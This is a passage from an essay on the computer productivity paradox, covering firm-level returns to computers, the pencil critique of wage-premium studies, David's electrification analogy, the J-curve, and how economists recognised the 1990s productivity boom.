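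They estimated a production function, an equation that relates a firm's output to the amounts of labor, computers and other capital it uses. The equation shows how much more a firm produces than another firm with fewer computers but the same amounts of everything else. Suppose a hypothetical company has output of $100 million and computers worth $2 million, and 10 percent more computer capital goes with 0.16 percent more output. The extra computers cost $200,000 and the extra output is worth $160,000 a year, a gross return of 80 percent.

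The returns they found were about that high. The 1993 version, *New Evidence on the Returns to Information Systems*, estimates a gross return of more than 50 percent a year and rejects the possibility that computers contributed nothing. *Paradox Lost?*, the version they published in 1996, puts the return at 81 percent. Their sample had six times as many firms as Loveman's had business units. The larger sample matters a good deal because computers are such a small part of a company's costs that random differences between firms can easily hide the effect of computers in a small sample.

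Most of the 81 percent return went to replacing machines that were rapidly losing their value; a personal computer had to return 68 percent just to break even. Haimowitz converted Brynjolfsson and Hitt's result into a net return of 36 percent, against 13 percent for capital in general, and used it in the national growth accounts. This raised the estimated contribution of computers to growth between 1972 and 1996 from 0.31 to 0.45 percentage points a year. Both sets of figures could therefore be right, with companies making excellent returns on their computers while the national figures barely moved.

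The firm-level results make general mismanagement unlikely, at least among large companies. They are much weaker evidence against redistribution, because a firm that takes customers from its rivals also shows a high return. Brynjolfsson and Hitt warned that causation was hard to prove. A company that is already doing well has more money to spend on computers, and a well-managed company may both buy more computers and get more out of everything else. A very similar problem soon overturned one of the best-known findings about computers and pay.

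### Computers, pencils and pay

The pay gap between American college graduates and people who had only finished high school grew from 38 percent in 1979 to 55 percent in 1989, and computers were an obvious possible cause. Alan Krueger, a Princeton economist, tested this idea with a large government survey that asked people in 1984 and 1989 whether they used a computer at work. The share who did rose from 24.6 to 37.4 percent. He circulated his results in 1991 and published them in 1993.

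Computer users earned far more than other workers, but they were also better educated and more likely to have office jobs. Krueger therefore compared people who were alike in more and more respects. For 1989, the results were:

| Workers compared | Extra hourly pay of computer users |
|---|---|
| All workers | 38.4% |
| Same education, experience, sex, union membership and other personal characteristics | 20.6% |
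| Also in the same broad occupation | 17.6% |
| In the same detailed occupation | 13.9% |
| In the same detailed occupation and the same industry | 11.4% |

Krueger checked whether computer users earned more only because employers gave computers to their most able workers. He found that people who used a computer only at work earned about 18 percent more than those who used none, while people who used one only at home earned 7 percent more. He reasoned that the two figures should have been similar if computer use were just a sign of ability. Among secretaries alone, computer users still earned 6 percent more in 1984 and 9 percent more in 1989. In another survey, of young people who had left education after high school, computer users earned about 11 percent more, and the gap hardly changed when he accounted for their grades, test scores and parents' education.

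He also telephoned temporary employment agencies in four cities. The 83 that answered reported that a secretary with computer skills typically earned $12.77 an hour, compared with $9.14 for an otherwise identical secretary without them. Most of the agencies gave their workers computer training and nearly always paid for it, which suggests that the skills had value.

Krueger tentatively concluded that using computers raised people's pay by roughly 10 to 15 percent, and that the spread of computers explained between a third and a half of the rise in the return to education. His work was careful for its time, but the results contained some warning signs. The premium shrank almost every time he compared more similar workers, so it might have shrunk further if he had been able to measure more of their differences. Electronic mail was the computer task associated with the highest pay, and Krueger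 himself attributed this to its use by senior executives.

DiNardo and Pischke (1997), in *The Returns to Computer Use Revisited*, tested the method with three large German surveys that asked workers about many kinds of tools, including computers. The wage premium for computer use was about as large in Germany as in the United States. But the same calculation also produced large premiums for people who used calculators, telephones, pens or pencils, and for people who sat down at work.

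No employer pays a large premium for the ability to use a pencil, because almost every worker has it. People who use pencils at work earn more because of the kinds of jobs they have and the abilities that got them those jobs, and the statistical controls did not remove these differences. A method that gave a false result for pencils could not be trusted for computers. *Computers and the Wage Structure*, a later paper from the Levy Economics Institute, adds that the premium Krueger found equaled the reward for about two extra years of schooling, which seems far too much for learning to use a word processor.

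DiNardo and Pischke showed that this comparison could not measure computers' effect on pay, which left open whether there was one. Spitz-Oener (2007), in *The Returns to Pencil Use Revisited*, writes that research on the subject more or less stopped after their paper, and she reopened it with a newer wave of the same German survey. Despite the problem with his original evidence, Krueger continued to argue, with David Autor and Lawrence Katz, for his larger idea that computers increased the demand for educated workers. According to NBER's *How Has Computer Use Changed the Labor Market?*, they estimated that computers might explain as much as 30 to 50 percent of the extra growth in that demand since 1970.

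People and companies seldom adopt a technology at random, which makes it hard to compare adopters with non-adopters. Early adopters usually differ from the rest in ways that affect their pay or profits, and a survey records only some of those differences. When researchers can neither assign the tool at random nor follow the same workers before and after they start using it, the pencil test is an easy check. They run the same comparison on something that could not have had the effect and see whether the effect appears anyway.

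The German study exposed the mistake six years after Krueger's working paper, but a sceptic could have tried the pencil test as soon as Krueger's results came out, because the first of the German surveys dated from the late 1970s. More years of the American survey would have made the mistake more convincing. The premium held steady up to 1993 while the share of workers using computers climbed to 47 percent, and Krueger had already taken this kind of stability as a sign that the effect was real.

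## From 1990: the argument that large technologies pay off late

In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), Paul David compared computers with electric motors and suggested that economists who found no gains from computers in the late 1980s might be looking too early. The popular press repeated the comparison widely, as Triplett noted, and it made delay one of the best-known explanations for the productivity paradox. In *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000), David defended the comparison against its critics and added newer figures.

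### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

In most American factories around 1880, a single steam engine or water wheel drove all the machines. It turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor (Devine, 1983, *From Shafts to Wires*). Leather belts carried the motion to shorter shafts and then down to the machines, which had to stand in rows underneath. All the shafts turned from morning to night, even if only a few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop the whole factory.

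Factory owners probably began driving machinery with electricity in 1883. At first they put a large motor where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts and belts. A mill could now draw power by wire from a distant river, but work inside it went on as before, and steam was often still cheaper in large plants.

In the 1890s some owners changed to group drive, in which each group of machines had its own motor and a short shaft. They could shut down one group while the others kept running, or put related machines together in a separate workshop. Coal use typically fell by 20 to 25 percent. But fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3 percent of production costs, so even the largest savings cut total costs by less than 1 percent.

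Unit drive gave every machine its own motor and eliminated the shafts. It needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to handle its machine's heaviest load. But it let owners arrange the machines in the order the work passed through them and run cranes through the space where the belts had been. New buildings could also be lighter, because the roof no longer had to hold up the shafts.

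The redesign brought much larger gains than cheaper power did. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports and found that electric driving often raised output by 20 or 30 percent with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers.

The table combines Devine's figures for American manufacturing with David's estimate of the electric share in 1889. The two productivity columns are indexes that start at 100 in 1879.

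| | Electric motors' share of power for machinery | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | Under 0.5% | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | Under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Output per hour rose by 12 percent between 1909 and 1919 and by 72 percent in the next ten years. Output per unit of capital had fallen for four decades and then rose by half. The rise in output per unit of capital fits David's account well, because a better layout lets a factory produce more with the same buildings and machines. He also found that the surge in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s was closely associated with the move to unit drive.

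### Why it took so long

Few owners wanted to scrap equipment that still worked, so unit drive spread mainly through new factories. Toolmakers also had to redesign their machines, which they had always built for belts. In 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30 percent of their models. Electricity was also hard to buy at first. In 1909 factories still generated the power for 64 percent of their motor capacity, and many small firms could not afford to generate their own. Engineers were still arguing in 1926 about whether group drive or unit drive was better.

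David adds an arithmetical reason for the delay. Suppose a new method cuts a factory's costs by 20 percent. Average costs across the industry fall by about 0.4 percent in a year when 2 percent of it converts, and by about 1.6 percent in a year when 8 percent does. New technologies usually spread slowly at first and fastest around the middle. The effect on productivity growth peaks a little after the halfway mark, because average costs are lower by then and each further saving is a larger percentage of them.

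By this measure, computers were still at an early stage when Solow made his remark. David calculates that computers provided 0.56 percent of the services that American businesses got from their equipment in 1979, 4.9 percent in 1985 and 13.8 percent in 1990. The share of factory power supplied by electric motors had risen from roughly 5 percent in 1899 to 11 percent in 1904.

An engineer in 1901 could learn that electric driving worked by visiting a converted factory and comparing its output with the year before, without waiting until the 1920s. Crocker's reports came from owners who had chosen to convert, so they may have overstated what other owners would gain, but they were right that electric driving increased output. By 1904 most observers expected unit drive to take over for nearly all large tools. They could not yet see its effect on manufacturing as a whole, because too few factories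 had converted, and they could not reliably predict how long the conversion would take. David calls the typical error of enthusiasts "technological presbyopia", or long-sightedness, because they see the distant future clearly but overlook the immediate obstacles.

The evidence from the 1920s is less conclusive for the whole economy. Manufacturers were also mechanizing the movement of materials within their plants. David considers this closely tied to electrification, but it makes it harder to say how much of the productivity gain came from electric motors alone. He reports that American total factor productivity, adjusted for the quality of labor and capital, grew by about 1.4 percent a year both from 1890 to 1929 and from 1929 to 1966. The surge in manufacturing was large, but it hardly shows in national averages over such long periods.

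### Steam was later and smaller

Nicholas Crafts, the historian whom Kishtainy cites on steam, measured its effect by growth accounting. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, adds together the contributions of stationary engines and railways to the growth of British labor productivity:

| | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| 1760 to 1800 | 0.01 |
| 1800 to 1830 | 0.02 |
| 1830 to 1850 | 0.20 |
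| 1850 to 1870 | 0.38 |
| 1870 to 1910 | 0.21 |

James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, so the peak came 80 to 100 years later. *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts, 2004), the published version of the same study, puts the gap at about 100 years. Railways accounted for 0.26 of the 0.38 points.

The benefits of steam power were delayed mainly by the need for better engines, whereas the later delay with electric motors came mainly from the need for better factories. In 1830 steam supplied no more power in Britain than water did, and steam engines made up about 1.5 percent of the capital stock. A year's steam power cost a Manchester textile mill about £20 per horsepower in both 1800 and 1830. The cost fell to £13 by 1850 and £8 by 1870, as engineers learned to build safe boilers for high-pressure engines. These engines burned less than half as much coal as Watt's engines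 for the same power.

Crafts did not count gains that steam may have produced indirectly, for example by letting manufacturers gather in large towns. He thinks these gains were negligible before 1850 and may have been important afterwards, so including them would probably make the peak higher but no earlier.

Even at its peak, steam added less to growth than computers did during the productivity paradox. Crafts uses an estimate that computers and related technology added 0.68 percentage points a year to US growth from 1974 to 1990. This is much higher than the quarter of a point for computer hardware alone because it also includes software, communications equipment and rising productivity at the companies that made these products. American statisticians also adjust computer prices for quality, which nobody has done for steam engines, but removing that adjustment would lower the estimate by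 less than 0.2 points. Crafts suggests that the real paradox may be how much people expected of computers.

His results also make the stricter sense of "transformative" hard to apply. Steam is the technology most people associate with the Industrial Revolution, yet it never added as much as half a percentage point a year to British productivity growth. If a technology has to match the whole Industrial Revolution to count as transformative, no single technology may ever have qualified.

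### The productivity J-curve

David was mostly describing gains that had not happened yet. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2018), Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue that companies also build valuable assets early on that statisticians fail to record. They do this through intangible investment, which is the training, reorganisation and new processes that a company needs before it can use a new technology well. Statisticians usually count only the cost of this work, so measured productivity growth is too low at first. It is too high later, when the company benefits from an asset that doesn't appear in the figures. Plotted over time, the error dips and then rises, roughly like a letter J.

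A hypothetical company employs 100 people, who each work 2,000 hours a year and produce $50 worth of goods an hour. It buys new software and takes ten people off production for two years to redesign its procedures and train their colleagues. The ten then go back to production, and the new procedures raise the company's output by 6 percent. This example leaves out the cost of the software.

| | Before | Each of the two years | Afterwards |
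|---|---|---|---|
| People in production | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| People reorganising | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Recorded output | $10.0 million | $9.0 million | $10.6 million |
| Unrecorded investment | 0 | $1.0 million | 0 |
| Recorded output per hour | $50 | $45 | $53 |
| Output per hour including the investment | $50 | $50 | $53 |

During the reorganisation, recorded output per hour falls by 10 percent. But if the ten people's work is worth as much as the goods they would otherwise have made, the company's true output has not fallen, because over the two years it has also built an asset worth $2 million.

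When they return to production, recorded output per hour jumps by 18 percent, from $45 to $53, although the company produces only 6 percent more per hour than it did at the start. Even that 6 percent is just an ordinary return on the company's investment in the new procedures. Suppose the procedures go out of date at a rate of 20 percent a year, and the company needs a 10 percent return on its money. An asset of $2 million then has to bring in $600,000 a year, which equals the extra output. Because nobody recorded the investment, an economist doing the growth accounting finds the same hours and machines producing more, and credits the whole $600,000 to total factor productivity.

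Syverson (2022), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, a talk on the same research, gives a formula for the whole economy. In a simple version, which assumes that intangible capital grows as fast as other capital, it is:

*true growth = (1 − s) × measured growth + s × (growth of intangible investment − growth of capital)*

"True growth" and "measured growth" refer to total factor productivity, and *s* is intangible investment as a share of total output, properly counted. Suppose *s* is 5 percent and measured growth is 1 percent a year. If intangible investment is growing by 20 percent a year and capital by 4 percent, true growth is 0.95 + 0.80, or 1.75 percent. If intangible investment later stops growing while capital grows by 6 percent, true growth is 0.95 − 0.30, or 0.65 percent.

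The error almost disappears when intangible investment and capital grow at the same rate, however large the investment is. Syverson found this for research and development. Stock prices suggest that each dollar companies spend on R&D comes with about another dollar of intangible assets. But companies have invested in R&D at a steady rate for decades, so the official growth figures are nearly right.

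### How long the understatement lasted

Brynjolfsson and his colleagues infer the size of unrecorded investments from stock prices. If investors value a company at much more than its recorded assets, the researchers treat the difference as intangible capital. An earlier study by Brynjolfsson, Lorin Hitt and Shinkyu Yang had found that each dollar of computer hardware and software was associated with about $12 of market value, give or take $4. Syverson's main calculations use $10 per dollar.

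On this assumption, true total factor productivity in 2016 was 3.7 percent above the official level because of hardware and 12.4 percent above because of software. The published version, *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021), puts the combined gap at 15.9 percent by the end of 2017. An updated summary of the working paper by Brynjolfsson and colleagues gives 11.3 percent for the end of 2004. The official figures were therefore still understating growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year between those dates, at least 25 years after VisiCalc went on sale. The error had already begun to reverse for hardware, but Syverson was less sure about software.

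These estimates are only as reliable as the $10 assumption. Syverson also tried $5, $3 and $2, and lower values mean less hidden investment and a smaller correction. A company's shares may be expensive because it has good managers or few competitors, and such companies may also buy more computers. The same problem made pencils look so valuable in the German wage surveys. Stock prices also reflect investors' hopes, so enthusiasm for a technology would appear in the calculation as intangible capital even if companies had built nothing useful.

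### Do computers resemble electric motors?

Triplett doubted that economists could learn anything about computers from David's comparison with electricity. The price of computing power had fallen more than two-thousandfold in about 45 years, while the price of electricity began to fall only in its fourth decade. He argued that the two technologies therefore spread in opposite ways. Mills beside streams kept their water wheels because water was cheaper, and electricity at first made it possible to build mills elsewhere. Computers, by contrast, quickly replaced mechanical calculators and punched-card sorters. Companies computerised their most valuable calculations first and moved on to less valuable ones as prices fell. As a graduate student, Triplett had to wait for the university's computer; by 1998 the computer on his desk was idle most of the time. If the best uses of computers came first,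 there was little reason to expect a surge decades later.

David replied that users care about the price of what a computer does for them, including its software, and that larger programs had used up much of the gain from faster processors. He cited Daniel Sichel's estimate that the price of computer services fell by 7.9 percent a year between 1987 and 1993. Electricity prices fell by 6.8 percent a year in the decade after 1902 and by 10 percent a year from 1912 to 1920. The comparison depends on the choice of years, since electricity prices fell by only 1.3 percent a year in the decade before 1902.

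David's other reply is more convincing. He argued that the pace of change depends on how hard it is to reorganise work, which cheap equipment does not make easier. In the 1980s many companies used personal computers partly as terminals for their old mainframes, much as factory owners had once attached electric motors to their old shafts. Packaged office software made reports look better and gave people new things to do, but David thought it had done little to change how companies organised their work. Triplett's own evidence supports David on this point. Triplett believed that the time users spent learning new systems cost far more than the systems themselves, and that companies usually recorded only the direct costs. This unrecorded learning time is the kind of intangible investment the J-curve requires.

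The comparison still cannot show that a late surge will come. Robert Gordon, whom Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite, argued in 2015 that the promise of the latest technology was unfounded. If he was right, waiting longer would not help. David accepted that the history of electricity did not rule out this possibility. He said it showed only that in 1990 it was too early to be disappointed, and warned against using it to predict whether or when computers would pay off.

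### What would count against the argument

Proponents of a technology can excuse any absence of results by saying that the benefits will come later. In their 1997 paper on computers, *Waiting for Godot*, Alan Blinder and Richard Quandt feared that "we may be condemned to an extended period of transition" in which the difficulties change but never end. Syverson's article for the Economic Innovation Group is open to the same objection. He writes that even persistently slow measured growth would not show that AI was having no effect. That is correct, but we would also see slow growth if AI had no effect, so slow growth cannot support his view either.

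Suppose a second company also takes ten people off production for two years, but its reorganisation fails. Its recorded output per hour also falls to $45. Nobody can use these figures to tell the two companies apart until the third year, when the first produces $53 an hour and the second is back at $50. Such failures are common. Triplett quotes a 1998 Wall Street Journal report that companies abandoned 42 percent of their information technology projects before finishing them.

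The historical examples don't settle the matter, because economists chose them knowing how they turned out. Steam, electricity and computers show that a technology can start slowly and succeed. To find out how often that happens, we would also have to count the technologies that started slowly and never succeeded. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also include "Engels' pause", about half a century in which British wages stagnated while industry and output grew, which makes it an odd example of missing productivity.

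The argument can be tested if its supporters say what they expect to find in the meantime. Companies that adopted the technology early and have finished reorganising should be doing better than similar companies that did not adopt it. Crocker's manufacturers reported such gains about 20 years before they appeared in the figures for all of manufacturing, and Brynjolfsson and Hitt's 600 firms got larger returns from computers over several years than over one. If early adopters still had no gains after ten years, that would be strong evidence against a delayed payoff.

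Researchers can also look for the unrecorded investment directly. For it to lower measured national productivity growth by one percentage point a year for ten years, it would have to rise by roughly a tenth of national output. Most of this investment is people's time, so about one working hour in ten would have to shift to training and reorganisation. Surveys of companies and employees would almost certainly show a shift that large. If they showed only a small one, the J-curve could explain only a small part of the missing growth.

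A late payoff should also come at a particular stage, even if nobody can name the year. Measured productivity growth should rise once more than half of an industry has adopted the technology and spending on reorganisation has levelled off. Electric motors passed the halfway mark in American factories in about 1919, and productivity growth then surged. If motors had reached 78 percent of factory power in 1929 and productivity had still been growing as slowly as before the First World War, that would have been strong evidence against David's explanation.

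The J-curve has already failed one such test. American productivity growth slowed after 2004, and in 2018 Brynjolfsson and colleagues thought unrecorded investment might be part of the reason. That could be true only if official statistics began to understate growth by more at about that time. In 2022 Syverson reported that the statistics had missed more growth before 2004 than afterwards, so the group's corrected figures made the slowdown larger, at least up to 2018.

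## 1995 to 2008: how long it took to recognise the computer boom

The productivity gains that economists had looked for in the 1980s appeared in the second half of the 1990s. According to Kahn and Rich, in *Tracking Productivity in Real Time*, output per hour in American business outside farming grew by about 1.5 percent a year from 1973 to 1995 and by about 3 percent a year from 1996 to 2006. Output per hour doubles in 47 years at the first rate and in 23 at the second. The change was not visible in official statistics when it began, and most forecasters took about four years to accept it.

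### The figures people had at the time

Later revisions make today's figures for the 1990s a poor guide to what people knew then. Edge, Laubach and Williams (2004), in *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth*, therefore collected real-time data, meaning the statistics as they stood on a given date. In January 1997, the official estimate of productivity growth in 1996 was 0.7 percent. It rose to 1.3 percent in January 1998, 2.5 percent in January 1999 and 2.7 percent in January 2000.

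The table compares the first estimate of each year's growth with the estimate made in early 2004. The last three columns give the long-run forecasts that the Congressional Budget Office, the White House's Council of Economic Advisers and a panel of professional forecasters published shortly after each year ended. All figures are percentages per year.

| Year | First estimate | Estimate in 2004 | Budget Office forecast | White House forecast | Surveyed forecasters |
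|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 1996 | 0.7 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 1997 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 1998 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 1999 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 2000 | 4.4 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 2001 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.2 |

In early 1997, just as the boom was starting, the surveyed forecasters were slightly more pessimistic than two years before. Their conclusion was reasonable given the figures they had, but those figures turned out to be too low. Four years later the early figures were too high. The Budget Office made its most optimistic forecast, 2.7 percent, when the first estimate for 2000 was 4.4 percent, which later revisions cut by more than a third.

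Errors of this size were normal. Anderson and Kliesen (2005), in *Productivity Measurement and Monetary Policymaking During the 1990s*, compared first estimates from 1985 to 2005 with the latest ones. Estimates of four-quarter productivity growth had changed by an average of about one percentage point, two thirds the size of the boom. Anderson and Kliesen concluded that the published figures did not clearly show faster growth until mid-1998.

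Forecasters also had good reason to react slowly to the figures they did have. They were trying to estimate trend growth, the lasting rate beneath quarterly noise and the business cycle, and a single good year says little about it. Edge and colleagues found that a simple rule reproduced the forecasters' behavior very well:

*new estimate = old estimate + 0.115 × (latest year's growth − old estimate)*

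Someone who believes the trend is 1.2 percent and then sees a year of 2.5 percent growth raises the estimate to only 1.35 percent. Under this rule, the estimate takes about six years to get halfway to the new rate after a lasting change in the trend.

The rule also shows how much of the delay came from bad data. It gives a trend of 1.0 percent in early 1997 and 1.9 percent in early 2000 using the figures available at the time, compared with 1.7 percent and 1.9 percent using the revised figures. With better statistics, forecasters would not have seen the dip in 1997 or the sudden jump three years later, but cautious forecasters would have reached about the same estimate in 2000.

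Economists had been just as slow to notice the productivity slowdown that began in 1973, so their slowness to recognise the computer boom had little to do with prejudice against computers. The Council of Economic Advisers lowered its estimate of trend productivity growth gradually, from 2.8 percent to 2.4 percent in 1974, 2.1 percent in 1977 and 1.5 percent in 1979. Many economists believe this delay led the Federal Reserve to keep interest rates too low and so contributed to the high inflation of the 1970s.

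### Counting software

Part of the jump in early 2000 came from a change in definitions. Until October 1999, American statisticians treated software that companies bought as something used up in production, like electricity, and left it out of gross domestic product (GDP). They then began counting it as investment, like machinery.

Suppose an economy produces $10 trillion of other goods and services in each of two years, while companies' spending on software rises from $200 billion to $300 billion. Measured output does not grow under the old rule but grows by about 1 percent under the new one, and so does productivity if people work the same hours.

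Edge and colleagues report that the changes in method introduced in 1999, including the one for software, added 0.4 percentage points a year to GDP growth for 1987 to 1994 and 0.2 points for 1995 to 1998. The changes therefore raised measured growth in both periods but made the acceleration slightly smaller. When the survey's organisers asked forecasters about the revision, they said it had raised their estimates of long-run growth by about 0.2 points on average. Their productivity forecast rose by 0.7 points between early 1999 and early 2000, so most of that rise must have had other causes.

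### How Greenspan came to distrust the data

Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Federal Reserve, suspected a change in productivity well before most forecasters did. *How Does the FOMC Learn About Economic Revolutions?* (Anderson and Kliesen, 2011) follows his reasoning through the published transcripts of meetings of the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), the Federal Reserve body that sets interest rates.

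In August 1992 the committee's staff put trend growth at 1 percent. Greenspan asked whether it might be higher. David Stockton, a staff economist, replied that productivity always rises quickly at the start of a recovery, and that in the early 1980s many people had mistaken such a rise for a better trend.

Greenspan returned to the subject that December, suggesting that computers had disappointed because companies lacked the software to use them well, and that the software was now arriving. Manufacturers had told him they were redesigning whole plants around computer systems. He said nobody would know for a while whether he was right. In September 1993, when official figures showed productivity falling while employers were hiring and lengthening working hours, he told the committee that "something is wrong with the data system". In December 1995 he cited Paul David's work on electric motors,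 called the productivity data "lousy", and guessed that it would take five to ten years to test his idea.

Greenspan's best argument came from costs and prices. If hourly pay rises by 4 percent and output per hour by only 1 percent, the labor cost of each unit rises by about 3 percent. Companies must then raise prices or accept lower profits. In the mid-1990s pay was rising and profits were strong, yet inflation stayed low. Greenspan concluded that output per hour had to be growing faster than the statistics showed. Later figures for large companies fitted this reasoning. In 1998 their hourly pay rose by 4 percent and their output per hour by 3.8 percent, so their labor cost per unit rose by only 0.2 percent.

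Greenspan also thought some of the detailed figures were absurd. They implied that output per hour in law, medicine and business services had fallen by about 2 percent a year since the late 1970s. At that rate, a typical lawyer would have produced a third less per hour after twenty years. In 1996 he asked two staff economists, Carol Corrado and Lawrence Slifman, to examine the data industry by industry. Anderson and Kliesen describe the resulting study as important evidence for Greenspan because it found falling productivity in service businesses, where hardly anyone thought a fall was plausible. In an earlier paper, they had written that the study confirmed the picture in the official data. Both descriptions can be true, since the study could reproduce the low official growth rate and still trace it to industries whose figures few people believed.

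The argument mattered because the committee had to set interest rates. Unemployment was falling, and the staff's models predicted that inflation would follow. If productivity was growing quickly, companies could afford higher wages without raising prices, and the committee could wait to raise rates. Greenspan persuaded it to wait for several years. In February 1997 he said that the one thing the committee knew about the official productivity data was that "they are wrong". The staff gradually raised its estimate of trend productivity growth, to 1.5 percent in May 1998 and about 2.25 percent by June 1999, when the White House still estimated 1.6 percent.

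Greenspan was right about the late 1990s, and the revised figures for 1996 support his complaint about the data. But he first suspected a change in 1992, and the later figures do not show one that early. The 2004 estimates put productivity growth at only 0.5 percent in 1993, 1.3 percent in 1994 and 0.6 percent in 1995. The official figure for 1995 was too high when he called the data lousy in December of that year.

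Anecdotes from businesses had also misled the committee before. Anderson and Kliesen found that in 1983 Frank Morris, the president of the Boston Federal Reserve, thought the staff's 1 percent estimate was a point too low because companies were cutting overheads and changing work rules. In 1984 he reported that firms expected "extraordinarily high productivity" from their new electronic equipment. Productivity growth then disappointed for another decade, although similar anecdotes in the 1990s proved right.

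The evidence on costs and prices was better than the anecdotes because other people could check it, and by 1997 it was good reason to think the official growth rate was too low. But it could not show whether faster growth would last. When the presidents of the regional Federal Reserve banks pressed Greenspan on this in May 1999, he admitted he could not see how the committee would separate a temporary rise from a permanent one "until after the fact".

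### How long a change takes to show

Waiting a few more quarters would not have settled the argument, because quarterly productivity growth varies too much. According to Kahn and Rich, annualised growth was above 5 percent or below zero in 43 percent of the quarters since 1947. The standard deviation was nearly 4 percentage points, so a typical quarter was about that far from the average.

Averaging several quarters reduces the noise. The average of *n* quarters has a standard error, or typical error, of 4 ÷ √*n* points. A common rule of thumb is to take a change seriously once it is at least two standard errors. A shift of *d* percentage points in trend growth therefore stands out when *d* = 8 ÷ √*n*, which gives:

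*number of quarters needed = (8 ÷ d)²*

| Shift in trend growth | Quarters needed | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 points | 131 | 33 |
| 1.4 points | 33 | 8 |
| 5 points | 3 | Less than 1 |

A shift of 1.4 points is roughly the size of the computer boom. A technology that did half as much for growth could take 33 years to show up in the national figures, even though it would have raised output per hour by about a quarter by then. A shift of 5 points would be transformative in the stricter, Industrial Revolution sense, and people would notice it within a year.

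The formula treats quarters as independent, but recoveries bring runs of good quarters and recessions bring runs of bad ones, so ten quarters of a boom contain less information than ten picked at random. It also treats the old growth rate as known exactly, when it is an estimate from noisy data, and it ignores revisions. After 33 quarters an observer has only about an even chance of seeing a clear result, because noise pushes the average below the threshold half the time. To raise the chance to about five in six, the observer has to wait until the shift equals three standard errors, which takes 74 quarters for a shift of 1.4 points.

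Falling noise shortens the wait. Kahn and Rich (2003) found in *Tracking the New Economy* that the standard deviation fell from 4.2 points in 1948 to 1973 to 3.0 points in 1974 to 1995 and 2.5 points in 1996 to 2002. With noise of 2.5 points, a shift of 1.4 points stands out after 13 quarters instead of 33, or after 17 if the observer also has to estimate the old growth rate from the 88 quarters between 1974 and 1995. Seventeen quarters from the start of 1996 ends in the spring of 2000, within months of when most forecasters changed their minds. The close match is partly luck, since nobody in 1996 knew that the figures would be so steady.

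### Adding consumption and pay

James Kahn and Robert Rich, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, tried to find the trend sooner by looking at pay and consumption as well as productivity. In standard growth theory, output per hour, inflation-adjusted pay per hour, and household consumption divided by hours worked all rise at the same rate in the long run. Pay follows output because workers receive a fairly stable share of income, and consumption follows because households spend a fairly stable share of it. A year of faster productivity growth may be noise, but a lasting change is more likely if pay and consumption speed up too.

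Their model splits each series into three parts:

*series = shared trend + effect of the business cycle + the series' own noise*

Kahn and Rich added a fourth series, hours worked, to help identify the business cycle. Employers cut hours in recessions and restore them in recoveries, so hours show how much of a change in the other series is likely to be temporary. They first removed the long-run trend from hours, because the theory does not tie that trend to productivity.

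The model allows the shared trend to grow at one of two rates, estimated from the data at 2.9 percent and 1.3 percent a year. It also estimates when the economy switched between them. For each quarter, it gives the probability that the trend is growing at the faster rate.

The extra series help because their errors are partly independent. If all three were equally noisy and their errors were unrelated, using them together would cut the wait from 33 quarters to 11. The real gain is smaller because a mistake in measuring inflation, for example, can affect all three.

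Kahn and Rich ran the model on the data available each August to find out what it would have shown at the time. In 1997 it gave little sign of a change. In 1998 the probability of fast growth rose distinctly, and by 1999 the results were almost the same as with 2006 data. In hindsight, the model dates the change to about 1997, so it would have given a clear signal within two years. Many economists accepted the change only during the recession of 2001, when productivity kept growing although it normally falls in a downturn.

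Kahn and Rich's model detected the faster growth sooner mainly because it included consumption and pay. Without them, the estimated probability of fast growth was still about 50 percent in 2002. Kahn and Rich found that share prices moved too much to be useful and made the results less steady even with hindsight, although Greenspan had treated the rising stock market as evidence of better productivity.

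The model's success in the 1990s is weaker evidence than it looks, because Kahn and Rich published it in 2003, when they already knew that growth had sped up, and chose a two-speed design that suited what had happened. The model also gave three false alarms when it was run on a later dataset cut off at earlier dates. It put the probability of a return to fast growth at 72 percent in 1977, 82 percent in 1986 and 67 percent in 1992. With the full data, the probabilities for those dates fell to 10 percent or less.

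### What caused the boom

Once economists agreed that growth had sped up, they had to explain it. By 2002 computers were a larger part of the economy than in Oliner and Sichel's 1994 study, and economists using growth accounting now found that they played a much bigger role in growth. Anderson and Kliesen summarise the two best-known sets of estimates, by Oliner and Sichel and by Dale Jorgenson, Mun Ho and Kevin Stiroh. Both teams attributed about three fifths of the acceleration to capital deepening, and about 80 percent of that to information technology. They also attributed about half of the rise in total factor productivity to information technology, mainly because chipmakers had become much more efficient. In total, information technology accounted for about two thirds of the acceleration in these estimates, and some studies of the time put its share at three quarters or more.

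The part about chipmakers depends on prices, because it is hard to count the output of an industry whose product changes every year. Oliner and Sichel inferred the industry's productivity from how quickly chip prices fell. If prices fall and the makers stay in business, they must be producing chips more cheaply. Official chip prices began to fall much faster in early 1997, so their method shows a surge in productivity then. But a specialist at the Bureau of Labor Statistics thought the change had probably come about because statisticians had started to collect some prices from catalogs and trade publications as well as from manufacturers. The chip industry did become much more productive in these years, but it is less certain how suddenly this happened.

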